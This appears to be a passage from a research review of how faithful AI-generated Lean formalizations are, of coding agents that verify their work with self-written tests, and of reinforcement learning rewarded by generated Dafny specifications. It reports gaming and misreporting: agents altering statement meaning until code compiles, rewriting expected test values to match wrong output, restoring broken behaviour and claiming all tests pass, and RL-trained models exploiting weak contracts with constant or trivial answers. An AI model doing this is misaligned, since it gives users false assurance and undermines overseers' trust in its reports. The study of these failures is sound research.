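Feedback alone almost tripled the number of accepted translations, but it made compiling weaker evidence that a translation was faithful. Without tools, 83% of the translations that compiled were accepted, compared with 63% with feedback alone. Search raised this share slightly, probably because the agent could look up what a definition means instead of trying names until one compiled.

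The agent's stopping rule may explain part of this. A run ended as soon as Lean reported no errors. The prompt included an instruction to check the meaning too, but nothing enforced it. When feedback was available, the judges accepted 82.9% of the translations from runs of one or two steps and only 11.5% from runs of 19 to 24 steps. Harder statements take more steps, so the length of a run isn't necessarily the cause. Still, an agent can remove an error message by changing a statement's meaning, and the pattern resembles what happens when a tool revises a contract until it verifies.

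### Two newer models and an older judge

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues gave the same 227 statements to two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Each had one attempt and no tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro was no longer available, so GPT-5.2 was the only judge. Using GPT-5.2 alone changed the verdict on at most three statements for each of the older systems.

| System | Compiled | Accepted | Compiled but rejected | Rejections classed as translation errors |
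|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 54 | 45 | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 agent with all tools | 198 | 131 | 67 | 54 |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 214 | 189 | 25 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 218 | 189 | 29 | 3 |

The judge accepted 83% of the statements from each of the two newer models, which had none of the agent's tools. Almost none of their 54 rejections seem to be their own mistakes. People classified the agent's rejections, while Claude Opus 5.5, which could run Lean, classified those in the other rows, and another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, checked its classifications. They attributed 32 of the newer models' rejections to mistakes by the judge, 11 to defective or ambiguous textbook statements, and 7 to both.

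Claude Opus 5.5 made the clearest real error, in a statement that was supposed to count the groups of size n by considering every group structure on the numbers from 0 to n − 1. Wherever the code compared two structures, Lean filled in the default multiplication for those numbers, so all the structures were treated as the same. The statement therefore implies that there is only one group of each size, which is already false for n = 4.

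Why would a judge that was mostly right about the agent's rejections be mostly wrong about these? Suppose a fraction e of a system's compiled translations are unfaithful, and the judge wrongly accepts a fraction m of those and wrongly rejects a fraction f of the faithful ones. Then the share of its rejections that are real errors is

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

If a judge accepts 10% of wrong translations and rejects 10% of correct ones, 79% of the translations it rejects are actually wrong when the system gets 30% of its translations wrong, but only 8% are when the system gets 1% wrong. A judge that is useful for checking a weak translator can therefore be misleading for a strong one. As translators improve, studies that report only how many translations an older model rejects will increasingly measure that model's errors.

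There is good evidence that GPT-5.2 graded translations inconsistently. In nine pairs of translations that Lean proved equivalent, it gave the two translations different grades, though equivalent statements should normally get the same grade. It also gave 10 to one translation and 2 to another that was essentially identical.

The low error counts for the newer models are less certain. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed its own translations, and the other reviewer came from the same company as GPT-6 Astra. A reviewer that shares a translator's misunderstanding will attribute the rejection to a mistake by the judge. Zhang and colleagues tested the two-model review on 69 translations that people had labelled, and it found 47 of the 57 unfaithful ones. Even allowing for that miss rate of about one in six, one of the newer models would have only about one real error among its rejections, and the other about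 four. But the errors in that test came from older systems and may have been easier to recognise.

The review also left out the 189 accepted translations from each model. In the two human audits that covered accepted translations, about 4% were unfaithful. At that rate, each newer model would have around eight more errors, more than the review found among the rejected translations. A better translator should have fewer, but nobody has counted them. The textbooks are also public, so the models may have seen the statements in training. The results show a very large improvement over GPT-5.2 on undergraduate statements, but they don't establish an error rate.

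### Kinds of error

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRx*, read about 2,000 mismatched pairs of informal and formal statements and sorted the errors into 28 categories. These belong to three groups:

| Group | What goes wrong | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | the mathematical content | wrong quantifier or logical connective; wrong function, exponent or index; a bound confused with a maximum that a function actually reaches |
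| Constraint | the conditions under which the statement holds, or its parts | missing or extra hypothesis; wrong range for a variable or a sum; faulty conclusion or helper definition |
| Implementation | how Lean evaluates an expression | subtraction and division of natural numbers; operators applied in an unexpected order |

Some errors could fit several categories, so *FormalRx* sets an order of priority. A wrong "and" in the conclusion, for example, counts as a semantic error rather than a faulty conclusion.

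To get enough examples, *FormalRx* used Claude Sonnet 4 to put errors of chosen kinds into correct statements. The counts in the resulting collection of 52,521 examples therefore don't show how often models make each kind of error when they translate. A small model trained on this collection identified the faulty part of a statement 75% of the time and corrected it 73% of the time, but these figures also come from planted errors.

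### Longer theorems

*ShadowBench* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used 178 problems at postgraduate and research level. Many have several conclusions, whereas most textbook exercises are short and have only one. For each problem, a system had to write the statement, any necessary definitions, and a complete proof.

One audit judged generated statements by breaking each intended theorem into smaller ones, called shadows. For the theorem "if A, then B and C", the shadows could be "if A, then B" and "if A, then C". A generated statement passes if Lean can prove that it implies every shadow and that the shadows together imply it. A statement that leaves out C fails because it doesn't imply the second shadow, and one that adds a further claim D fails because the shadows don't imply it. People reviewed the intended theorems, and Lean confirmed that each theorem is equivalent to its shadows taken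 together.

The best system combined Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, with a set of Lean tools called Numina-Lean-Agent. Its output compiled for 110 of the 178 problems (61.8%) and passed for 20 (11.2%). Since the output had to include a proof, most of the other 90 that compiled are valid proofs of theorems other than the ones requested.

Of the 110 statements, 20 followed from the intended theorem but didn't imply all of it, so they were too weak. Only 5 were too strong. For another 65, Lean could not establish an implication in either direction. The requirement to write a proof may have pushed the system towards weak statements, since these tend to be easier to prove. As with the textbook statements, tools helped more with compiling than with meaning. Adding Numina-Lean-Agent to this system raised the share of statements that compiled by 41.6 percentage points and the share that passed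 by 8.4.

Han and colleagues also compared several automatic methods with the verdicts of two mathematicians. The statements tested had all compiled and came from six older or weaker configurations. A false positive is an unfaithful statement that a method accepts, and a false negative is a faithful one that it rejects.

| Method | Share of accepted statements that were faithful | Share of faithful statements accepted |
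|---|---|---|
| Accept everything that compiles | 17.8% | 100% |
| Majority of nine votes from three models | 23.5% | 9.3% |
| BEq+, which tries to prove equivalence with one reference statement | 40.0% | 18.6% |
| Shadows | 100% | 93.0% |

The panel of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 often accepted unfaithful statements and often rejected faithful ones. Its verdicts matched the mathematicians' on 78.5% of the statements, whereas rejecting every statement would have matched on about 82%. BEq+ often failed because it checks only the final statement. It can miss an error in a supporting definition or reject a faithful theorem worded differently from the reference.

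Model judges did much worse here than in *Beyond Compilation*, where people confirmed 95.7% of the accepted translations. The difference probably comes from the material. The *ShadowBench* solutions contain 4.5 supporting declarations on average, and fewer than a fifth of the statements that compiled were faithful, so the judges had many more chances to accept a bad one. A panel of judges did far better on a small model's translations of ProofNet, a collection of undergraduate exercises. Of the translations the panel accepted, 86.5% were faithful, and it accepted 88.9% of the faithful ones. Among the 16 models that Han and colleagues tried on ProofNet, the share of translations that compiled exceeded the share that passed by only 2.1 points on average. Because these exercises are short, that small gap is weak evidence about longer theorems.

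### Errors in the benchmarks

Han and colleagues left 31% of the problems out of the ProofNet comparison because the reference statements were known to be faulty. Such faults are common. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) examined five collections of Lean problems used to compare theorem-proving systems. They wrote programs that look for typical hazards, such as division without a guarantee that the divisor isn't zero, and ran them on 13 versions of the collections.

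The programs reported 4,833 possible faults, of which 398 came with machine-checked evidence, such as a counterexample or a proof that the hypotheses contradict each other. These numbers aren't error rates, because several of the 13 versions contain the same problems and many warnings are false alarms. Also, 199 of the 398 confirmed faults are axioms in one collection, ProverBench. Lean accepts an axiom without proof, so a system could "solve" such a problem by citing the axiom.

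Other examples show how a statement can drift from its source. One ProverBench problem is about whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy and uses u as shorthand for y − 2x. The Lean version introduces u as a separate number and never says what it equals:

```lean
theorem general_solution_quadratic_equation (x y : ℤ) (u : ℤ) (n : ℕ) :
    x^2 + y^2 - 1 = 4 * x * y → x + u * Real.sqrt 3 = (2 + Real.sqrt 3)^n
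```

With x = 0, y = 1, u = 0 and n = 0, the equation on the left holds but the one on the right becomes 0 = 1. The English problem mistakenly swaps x and u in the solution, so even a faithful translation would have been false.

In CombiBench, a theorem statement was meant to assume that N is the smallest period of a sequence. It required that no smaller natural number be a period, but 0 is a natural number, and every sequence repeats after 0 steps. No sequence could meet the requirement, so the theorem was true regardless of its conclusion.

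Auditors can also misjudge which discrepancies matter. Ammanamanchi and colleagues print a ProofNet linear algebra exercise whose Lean version omits the hypothesis, which they call essential, that a vector space V is finite-dimensional. The Lean version does differ from the textbook, but the theorem is true without the hypothesis. It states that V has a subspace that meets the null space of a linear map only at zero and whose image under the map is the map's entire range. Such a subspace exists whatever the dimension of V.

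These faults can make scores too low or too high. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems that had been impossible as stated, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 then solved 3 of them and Kimina-Prover solved 2. Repairing statements that were too weak lowered the success rates on ProofNet.

A statement that is too weak can also make a result look more important than it is. The AI system Aristotle proved a formal version of Problem 124 from Paul Erdős's list of open questions. The formal version was weaker than Erdős intended, and nobody noticed until the system found a trivial proof.

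Asking a model to find errors in theorem statements produces many false alarms. On 92 problems, many of them with known errors, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors that Ammanamanchi and colleagues were looking for, but only 24% of its reports were correct, so a person would have to check about four reports to find one error.

### Definitions spread over a project

A theorem statement can also be wrong because of a definition in another file. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a textbook that defines F early on as either the real or the complex numbers. A later exercise relies on this definition without repeating it, and ProofNet's version covers only the complex numbers. Experts had included that version in the benchmark, but other experts later judged it unfaithful, and a reader couldn't tell who was right from the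 exercise alone.

Feng and colleagues collected 460 formal statements and definitions, together with the passages that determine their meaning. Four specialists spent about eight person-months linking each phrase to the corresponding piece of Lean and marking the mismatches. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the eight models tested, found every mismatch in 34.3% of the faulty items. It found the mismatch in about 70% of items with only one (calculated from the published figures), but found all of them in only 4.5% of items with two or more. These rates would be higher if the model only had to say whether an item was unfaithful, rather than locate each fault, but someone repairing a statement does need to find all its faults.

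Models also rarely recognised that they lacked information. When Feng and colleagues withheld the surrounding text from items whose meaning depended on it, GPT-6 Astra classed only 28.2% of these items as undecidable. In most of the other cases, it gave a definite verdict that the remaining text couldn't support.

The mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 show the same problem at full scale. Each Lean project there may contain hundreds of files, and its main theorem can be as short as this:

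```lean
theorem main : MainStatement
```

The meaning is all in `MainStatement` and the definitions it uses. In *MechAlign*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote a tool that collects every definition on which a theorem's meaning depends, leaving out the proofs. They applied it to 201 main theorems from 173 of OpenAI's projects. To understand a theorem, a reader would need a median of 17 supporting declarations from the project and a maximum of 1,041.

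The theorem above comes from a paper on hyperbolic groups, a topic in geometry. The paper says that there is a two-dimensional complex, a shape made of points, edges and triangles, with certain properties. In the Lean project, a complex has a field called `n`, which is the number of points, though a hurried reader might take it for the dimension. The Lean statement is too weak because neither the definition of a complex nor the other conditions in `MainStatement` limit the dimension. A three-dimensional shape with the same properties would also satisfy the theorem.

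OpenAI had disclosed in its project notes that the Lean version doesn't cover the dimension. But when Shen and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to compare the paper's claim with the project, it reported a match despite having access to every file. It had concentrated on the details of the proof. Only 24 of the 4,550 declarations that the theorem's file draws on determine what the theorem means, so Shen and colleagues think a reviewer should start with those.

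Their study is preliminary. It gives no count of confirmed errors, and people haven't yet checked the model-assisted verdicts. Most of the comparisons used the descriptions in the Lean files, which may differ from the papers. In November 2026, Xena wrote that nobody had systematically carried out the tests needed to interpret OpenAI's Lean code. It is therefore still unknown how many of these theorems match their papers in every detail.

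### Short statements built on shared definitions

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is far larger than any of these projects, but its statement was easier to check. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap*, a website that maps the whole proof, shows that two of its 175,187 files contain the entire claim. The claim is that every zero of the Riemann zeta function has real part ½, except those at −2, −4, −6 and so on.

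The only concept there that could easily be defined wrongly is the zeta function, and Alpöge used the definition already in Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described that definition and Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* before the proof existed, so no one could have adjusted the definitions to suit it. Their project also used the definitions to prove known results, including Dirichlet's theorem that certain evenly spaced sequences of whole numbers contain infinitely many primes. A serious mistake in the definitions would probably have made such proofs fail.

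Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, ruled out the possibility that the proof came with an altered copy of Mathlib by comparing all 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official ones, byte for byte, on the day of the release. The Lean and Mathlib communities also put Mathlib's statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, so that their comparison with it didn't depend on Alpöge's code.

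The release also proves a more general hypothesis about a family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions. The project defines this statement and three others itself, rather than using definitions that others had already written and vetted. Sutherland confirmed that all five theorems match separately stated versions, but someone also has to read these four statements and judge whether they are right. An expert can do this quickly because the statements are short and use Mathlib's existing L-functions.

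Most new mathematics lacks these advantages. The paper on hyperbolic groups needed its own definitions of a complex, a disk and a group action, which no earlier users had tested. Specialists have probably already discussed and formalized the statement of a famous conjecture, but a new theorem's statement has usually only just been written by its author or the author's model.

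## Coding agents that rely on tests they wrote themselves

A coding agent is a language model that can edit a project's files and run commands. It chooses what to look at and when to write a check, which researchers decided in the experiments above. It changes the code, runs the tests it selects and reports that the work is done. Three studies from the autumn of 2026 let agents work this way, then evaluated the results with tests the agents had not seen.

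### Twenty requests in a row

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) introduced BOBA-Bench, which has 280 chains of 20 requests from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request covers a stretch of history in which the developers changed both code and tests. For each request, the agent starts a new conversation with a written specification and the code it left after the previous request. The researchers then run the developers' tests for that request and all earlier ones, without telling the agent the results.

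Models, mainly versions of Claude Opus, also wrote the specifications. The model received the developers' tests, commit messages and linked issues, but not their code, and had to describe exactly what the tests check. If a specification left out a detail that a test depends on, the omission would look like an agent's mistake.

Cuadron and Gupta therefore audited the specifications in two ways. First, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 tried to carry out each request starting from the developers' code. Between them they solved 78% of the requests in the final benchmark, but both models failed on 20% in all 16 attempts. Second, three models from different companies compared each specification with the hidden tests. All three accepted about three-quarters of the specifications immediately, and the others were kept only if all three accepted a rewritten version. Cuadron and Gupta later removed 14 chains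 whose hidden tests depended on how the developers had carried out an earlier request. No person has yet reviewed the specifications, although a review of 80 requests is planned.

### How small failure rates add up

Ten models each attempted every chain eight times. The final code passed all the hidden tests in 51% of attempts on average, ranging from 39.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 66.7% for Claude Opus 5.5.

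Within the chains, the models completed 66% to 84% of the requests. These figures understate how well the models handle a single request, because a request also counts as incomplete if an earlier failure remains unfixed. New failures appeared at only 8.6% of requests.

Even a low failure rate matters over 20 requests. If the chance of a first failure is *h* at each request, the share of chains with no failure at all is

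(1 − h)^20

With *h* at 4.6%, this is 39%, close to what the models achieved. The average of 51% is higher because it includes chains in which the agent later fixed what it had broken, though only 27% of the tests that failed at some point later passed again.

A failure also makes the next request harder. Three models attempted the same requests starting from their own faulty code and from the developers' code, and failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often when starting from their own. The fault seems to matter much more than who wrote the code, because when all the earlier work had passed its tests, every model did nearly as well on its own code as on the developers', with a difference of at most four points.

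### What a passing test run indicates

The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions. Submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. Since 59% of the failures followed a passing run, the rate for the other submissions must have been about 9%, so a passing run made little difference.

The agent often relied on tests it had not written. In a sample of 300 failures from five models, it had written a test file in only 22%, even counting temporary files. In 184 of the 300, its last test run passed and it claimed success, and in half of these that run used the project's existing tests. Existing tests can show that a change has broken something old, but they seldom cover a new feature.

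Tests can also be out of date. In one chain of requests for lkml, a library that reads and writes a data-modelling language, an early request changed the output format by removing a colon, and the agent did this correctly. The developers had updated two old tests to match, but the benchmark hides such updates, so the tests in the agent's copy still expected the colon. Two requests later, Claude Fable 5 ran the project's tests, saw the two failures and put the colon back. It reported that all 87 tests passed, but restoring the colon had broken correct code.

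*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly weak link between agents' own tests and hidden ones. The benchmark's 73 tasks, in Python, TypeScript, Rust and Go, each follow one feature through 2 to 10 stages. Each of the ten agents did each task in a single session, so it could remember its earlier work. The stages are large, with a median of 426 changed lines of source code in the developers' version. As in BOBA-Bench, a model wrote the specifications, but here people checked every task.

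The table uses the result of the last test command that the agent ran in each stage:

| Stages | Share that passed the hidden tests of new behaviour |
|---|---|
| All | 50.4% |
| Agent's last test run passed | 52.7% |
| Agent's last test run failed | 45.2% |
| Last run passed, and the previous stage had passed its hidden tests | 71.3% |
| Last run passed, but the previous stage had failed its hidden tests | 24.5% |

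The previous stage's result predicted whether an agent would pass the next stage far better than the agent's own tests did. This could partly be because hard tasks produce failures at every stage. But when Wang and colleagues compared agents on the same stage of the same task, 72.6% passed after a successful stage and 29.0% after a failed one. In 95% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error.

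Agents also tended to dismiss failing tests. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended on a failing test, the agent attributed the failure to something unrelated or to an earlier problem. The agent had run the same test on the code from the start of the stage in only 23 of those 321, though this would have shown whether the test was already failing. Some dismissals were probably justified, since 45.2% of the 367 stages passed the hidden tests.

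### Test suites written from the request alone

Cuadron and Gupta also measured the quality of self-written tests directly. Four models each wrote test suites from a specification without seeing any code, with eight suites for one request per project. The researchers ran the suites on the developers' correct code and, if the same model had written a wrong implementation of that request, on that implementation too.

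| Model | Suites that passed the correct code | Suites that failed wrong code | Projects with wrong code to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 55.9% | 13.0% | 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.2% | 83.5% | 20 |
| Kimi K3 | 35.5% | 68.5% | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.1% | 50.8% | 10 |

Many suites were too strong, and many were too weak. GLM-5.2's suites rejected 83.5% of the wrong code, but they also failed to pass the correct code 58% of the time. GPT-5.6's suites rejected correct code more often than wrong code. That comparison is rough because the wrong code came from few projects, and GPT-5.6's 50.8% rejection rate for wrong code could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 78%.

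A test suite can reject correct code because the specification left a detail open. For example, if a specification requires an error for negative numbers but doesn't specify its type, a test that expects a `ValueError` will reject a program that raises a `TypeError`, although either error meets the requirement. The specifications in BOBA-Bench cover only what the developers' tests check, so a model that tests anything further has to guess what the developers did.

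Correct code fails a test suite if even one of the suite's expectations is wrong. If a suite has 20 independent expectations and each is right 96% of the time, correct code passes only 44% of the time. Between 11% and 24% of the suites couldn't run at all.

In experiments by Konstantinou and colleagues, tests written without access to the code scored best, but the score ignored false alarms because it counted only tests that passed on the reference program. A coding agent has no reference program, so it can't discard false alarms this way.

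### When the code and the test share a mistake

In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) looked more closely at how agents' checks fail. They used 17 function-writing tasks from finite element analysis, which calculates how a structure responds to forces by dividing it into small pieces. Six models attempted each task five times with each of two sets of agent tools. In 249 of the 1,020 runs, the agent submitted code that gave wrong results.

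Three model judges sorted these 249 runs into categories, using definitions that the researchers had developed partly by reading more than 20 runs themselves. A fourth model decided the 145 cases on which the judges disagreed. A run could belong to several categories:

| Problem with the agent's checks | Share of the 249 runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant cases left untested | 73.1% | tests used only a perfect cube, and the code failed on a distorted shape |
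| Only general properties checked | 70.3% | the agent took the symmetry of a matrix as evidence that the formulas were right |
| Code and reference calculation shared an unvalidated assumption or error | 28.5% | both misread the same material parameter |
| Test or its interpretation changed to fit the code | 12.0% | the agent replaced a correct expected stress with one that matched its wrong output |
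| Code changed after the last test | 6.0% | an untested revision produced negative values for a quantity that can't be negative |
| Assertions too permissive | 4.4% | the allowed error was larger than the expected movement, so an answer of zero would pass |

The shared mistakes most resemble the misled contracts and tests described earlier, but the agent didn't need to copy anything from faulty code. In the example, Kimi K3 misread the parameter once and used that reading for both the function and the expected results. Its tests passed, but the function failed four of the five independent checks.

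The percentages don't show how much each problem contributes to failure, because the researchers examined only failed runs, and the tests in successful runs may have been just as narrow. Also, whenever an agent's tests pass on faulty code, someone can say afterwards that the tests left out the relevant case.

Hamdi and colleagues also asked 15 models to write tests without running any code. A test counted as successful if it accepted a reference program and rejected every faulty program assigned to it. Claude Fable 5.1 was the best at writing the functions, succeeding in 87.1% of trials, but only 49.9% of its tests were successful. GPT-6 Astra did best on tests, with 82.6%. These rates are for single tests, so they should be higher than rates for whole suites. The descriptions were also probably more specific than those in BOBA-Bench, since they gave the numerical method, the array layouts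 and the conditions for raising an error. The models were also told what each test should cover.

In a further trial, one model wrote the code and another tested it without seeing the source. With GPT-6 Astra as the coder and Claude Fable 5.1 as the tester, 79 of 85 submissions (92.9%) were correct, compared with 75 (88.2%) when the roles were reversed. GPT-6 Astra had succeeded 82.4% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.1 87.1%, when writing the functions in a single response with no tools. The study didn't run either model alone with tools, so the improvement could come from running and revising the code as much as from having a separate tester.

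### Three explanations for the same failure

When an agent's code passes the agent's own tests but fails the hidden tests, the agent may have written a bad test, the request may have been ambiguous, or the agent may have stopped before checking enough. A record of what the agent did is often consistent with all three explanations.

One case comes from cleo, a Python library for command-line programs. Request 8 in the chain added three markers, each of which turns a function into a command when placed above it. GPT-5.6 implemented this correctly. Request 9 asked for the markers to work in combination but didn't mention a marker used alone. In its new conversation, GPT-5.6 treated the markers as having no earlier behaviour to preserve, because they came from the latest commit. It rewrote two of them, and they no longer created a command when used alone. Its own checks and the project's 41 tests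 of that part of the code passed, but two hidden tests from request 8 failed.

One could blame request 9 for what it left out, the checks for covering only the combined form, or the agent for not looking more closely at what its earlier code did. Four other models failed the same two tests on their first attempts and five passed, so the request was misleading but possible to fulfill.

Two attempts to measure the role of ambiguity gave different results. In FeatureArc, the first author examined 60 stages in which the agent's checks covered every stated criterion and passed, but the hidden tests failed. The first expectation that the agent missed was explicit in a specification in 34 cases, followed from the specifications in 12 and from the existing code in 14. Since all 60 expectations had support, ambiguity explains little there. However, a requirement can seem clearer to someone who already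 knows the answer, and the researchers had removed defective tasks beforehand.

In BOBA-Bench, model judges attributed 795 of 4,787 failures (17%) to hidden tests that were stricter than the specification or conflicted with it. The 17% is approximate, because two model judges chose the same cause only 55% of the time in an earlier round of labelling. Experiments that change one condition at a time, such as whether the model is given faulty code, separate causes better than labels assigned afterwards.

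### A verdict from outside

Another agent might be able to catch the errors that an agent misses in its own work. Cuadron and Gupta had each of the ten models review 2,180 finished implementations. Half were wrong, and each of these had a correct counterpart by the same model for the same request. The reviewers could write and run tests.

On average, the reviewers were right 53% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Seven models accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong code. The other three, all from OpenAI, were stricter but rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct code. They were also much more lenient with their own wrong code than with that of other models. The reviewers' tests failed the wrong version and passed the correct one in only 2% to 13% of pairs. These cases were hard because each wrong implementation was one that an agent had submitted as finished. The sample therefore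 leaves out mistakes that agents catch themselves, and the 53% doesn't apply to code in general.

Reliably telling agents that their code had failed did help, even without an explanation. In another run of the chains, whenever one of the first 19 requests left a hidden test failing, the agent received the specification again with a message that verification had failed, and had one chance to repair the code. The average share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 percentage point for GPT-5.6 to 22 for GLM-5.3, and for three of the ten models it was small enough to be due to chance. The repairs also increased the share of chains in which a passing test broke, by 3 to 9 percentage points.

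When the message also named the failing tests, Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 44.5% of its failures in one round, compared with 16.8% after the bare message. When the bare message was repeated for up to four rounds, it repaired only 28.8%.

The hidden tests behind these messages catch every failure that counts in the benchmark, and no user has such a checker. Cuadron and Gupta tested one kind of imperfection by also rejecting correct work at random. This experiment used 100 chains, with each chain in a single conversation:

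| Checker | Chains completed by GPT-5.6 | Chains completed by GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 49% |
| Catches every failure, no false alarms | 60% | 64% |
| Catches every failure, rejects 10% of correct work | 58% | 64% |
| Catches every failure, rejects 50% of correct work | 47% | 53% |

Occasional false alarms did little harm, but at a rate of 50% most of the benefit was gone. The self-written suites rejected correct code between 44% and 70% of the time and also missed many faults, so they would probably help less than the checker in the last row. A wrong test may also do more harm than a random rejection. The agent's code still passed after about 98% of the false alarms, perhaps because the message gave it nothing specific to change. A wrong test does point to a specific change, as when the outdated tests in lkml led Claude Fable 5 to put the colon back.

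## Training runs rewarded by generated specifications and tests

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. When the task is to write code, the score, or reward, can come from a verifier or a test suite. No person has to grade the attempts, so a run can include hundreds of thousands of them. But the reward is the algorithm's only measure of whether an attempt is good, so the model learns to write whatever the verifier or tests accept, including wrong programs.

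Training can turn a rare error in a checker into a common one. Most of the experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it, which compares several attempts at the same task. An attempt with reward *r* has the advantage

(r − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group)

and attempts with a positive advantage become more likely. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard task. Seven are genuine but fail and earn 0, and one earns 1 by exploiting a weak postcondition. The exploit has an advantage of about 2.6, and each genuine attempt has one of about −0.4. If the model produces such an exploit only 1% of the time, at least one still appears in about 8% of groups of eight, and a run usually returns to each task many times. In a benchmark that only measures the model, the same 1% would hardly change the score.

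### Constant answers that Dafny accepted

In the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to write Dafny programs. For each task, the model received an English description, a contract and an empty method to fill in. A program earned a reward of 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. It also earned 0 if it changed the contract or switched off verification. Tan used 618 tasks for training and held out 265 for evaluation.

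The average reward on the held-out tasks rose from 0.022 before training to 0.581 at step 430. By step 500 it had fallen to 0.539, although the reward on the training tasks had reached 0.752. Because the reward includes partial credit, an average of 0.581 means that between 53% and 58% of the programs verified.

Tan then read the model's answers to five of the held-out tasks, which the system had logged throughout the run. One task was about packing cowbells, and its only postcondition was `ensures result >= 0`. The model's whole program was this:

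```dafny
result := 0;
```

In another task, the program had to compute the remaining area of a farm. The contract included a helper function, `RemainingFarmArea`, that contained the formula, and the postcondition required the program's result to equal the helper's. The model satisfied the postcondition by just calling the helper.

The two contracts have different faults. The cowbell contract is too weak, so the model earned a full reward for a wrong program. The farm contract is exact, and the program that calls the helper is right if the contract's formula is right, but the model could earn the reward without working anything out. The rule against changing the contract caught neither case because the model had left both contracts unchanged.

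The tasks came from the part of the Vericoding benchmark taken from APPS, a set of ordinary programming problems without formal specifications. Their specifications were also machine-written, through autoformalization, but Tan's account of the benchmark doesn't name the model.

Five tasks are too few to show how much of the rise in reward came from exploits, but the logged answers became shorter during training and settled into fixed patterns, which is consistent with exploits contributing to the rise. Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate all the benchmark's Dafny tasks for difficulty, faithfulness to the English, and how much of the solution the contract revealed. Only 196 of the 677 APPS tasks passed this filter, although some of the others may have failed only because they were too easy.

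In a new run on filtered tasks from the whole benchmark, the held-out reward peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. These tasks were harder, came from more sources and required a different answer format, so the difference from 0.581 doesn't measure exploitation either. In a later setup that let the model revise its program after reading Dafny's error messages, training raised the share of tasks solved from 9.7% to 31.1%.

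### Rewarding a model for writing specifications

Tan's model had to satisfy existing contracts. Two other projects trained models to write contracts for existing Dafny programs. In that setting, rewarding verification alone encourages weak contracts even more directly.

Yan, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Re:Form*, measured what this reward does. They started from 20,000 programs for which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the specifications, and trained Qwen2.5 models on some of these examples before using reinforcement learning. One version of the reward depended only on whether the output compiled and verified. The other added a bonus if Dafny could prove the specification at least as strong as Claude's, which required two things:

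- wherever Claude's precondition holds, the model's precondition holds too
- wherever Claude's precondition and the model's postcondition hold, Claude's postcondition holds too

| Model size | Training | Verified | At least as strong as Claude's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | Examples only | 48.0% | 26.6% |
| 3 billion parameters | Reward for verifying | 85.2% | 30.7% |
| 3 billion parameters | Reward for verifying, plus the bonus | 75.0% | 44.7% |
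| 14 billion parameters | Examples only | 62.9% | 34.2% |
| 14 billion parameters | Reward for verifying | 92.6% | 37.3% |
| 14 billion parameters | Reward for verifying, plus the bonus | 85.9% | 55.3% |

The reward for verifying raised the verification rate by 30 to 37 percentage points, but the share of strong specifications by only 3 or 4. Some of the postconditions produced under this reward were trivially true, such as `"abc" == "abc"`. Others constrained the result only slightly. For a method that finds a princess in a grid, a model trained this way wrote a postcondition requiring only that the returned coordinates lie between −1 and the edge of the grid.

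With the bonus, the model wrote a specification that requires the returned square to contain the princess or, if both coordinates are −1, the grid to have no princess. It is stronger than Claude's specification in that it covers grids without a princess, which Claude's excluded. As printed, however, it places no condition on a result with exactly one coordinate equal to −1, such as (−1, 3), which Claude's postcondition rejects. Yan and colleagues present the new specification as strictly stronger, but it is weaker in this respect.

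Yan and colleagues also sorted 115 failures of the 3-billion-parameter model. They classed 60 (52.2%) as weak (the specification had some content but required too little), 51 (44.3%) as unverifiable, and 4 (3.5%) as trivial (the specification was empty). This model was trained with the bonus, which an empty specification rarely earns, so the counts don't show what failures a reward for verification alone would produce.

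The "weak" class also mixes different kinds of cases, including some where the comparison with Claude's specification failed to parse. Yan and colleagues give the example of a program that handles weather data. Claude's precondition requires every reading to be at least −273.15, which is absolute zero in degrees Celsius, but the readings also include humidity and pressure. The trained model required humidity and pressure to be at least 0, which is more sensible. Its precondition counted as a failure because it excludes negative humidities that Claude's allows.

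Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, replaced the comparison with tests. A model proposed inputs for each program, the researchers ran the program to get the outputs, and the model then suggested wrong outputs that a weak specification might accept. The reward has four parts:

| Condition | Reward |
|---|---|
| The output contains usable Dafny code | 0.05 |
| The code compiles | 0.15 |
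| The code verifies | 0.30 |
| The specification rejects wrong outputs | 0.50 × the share rejected |

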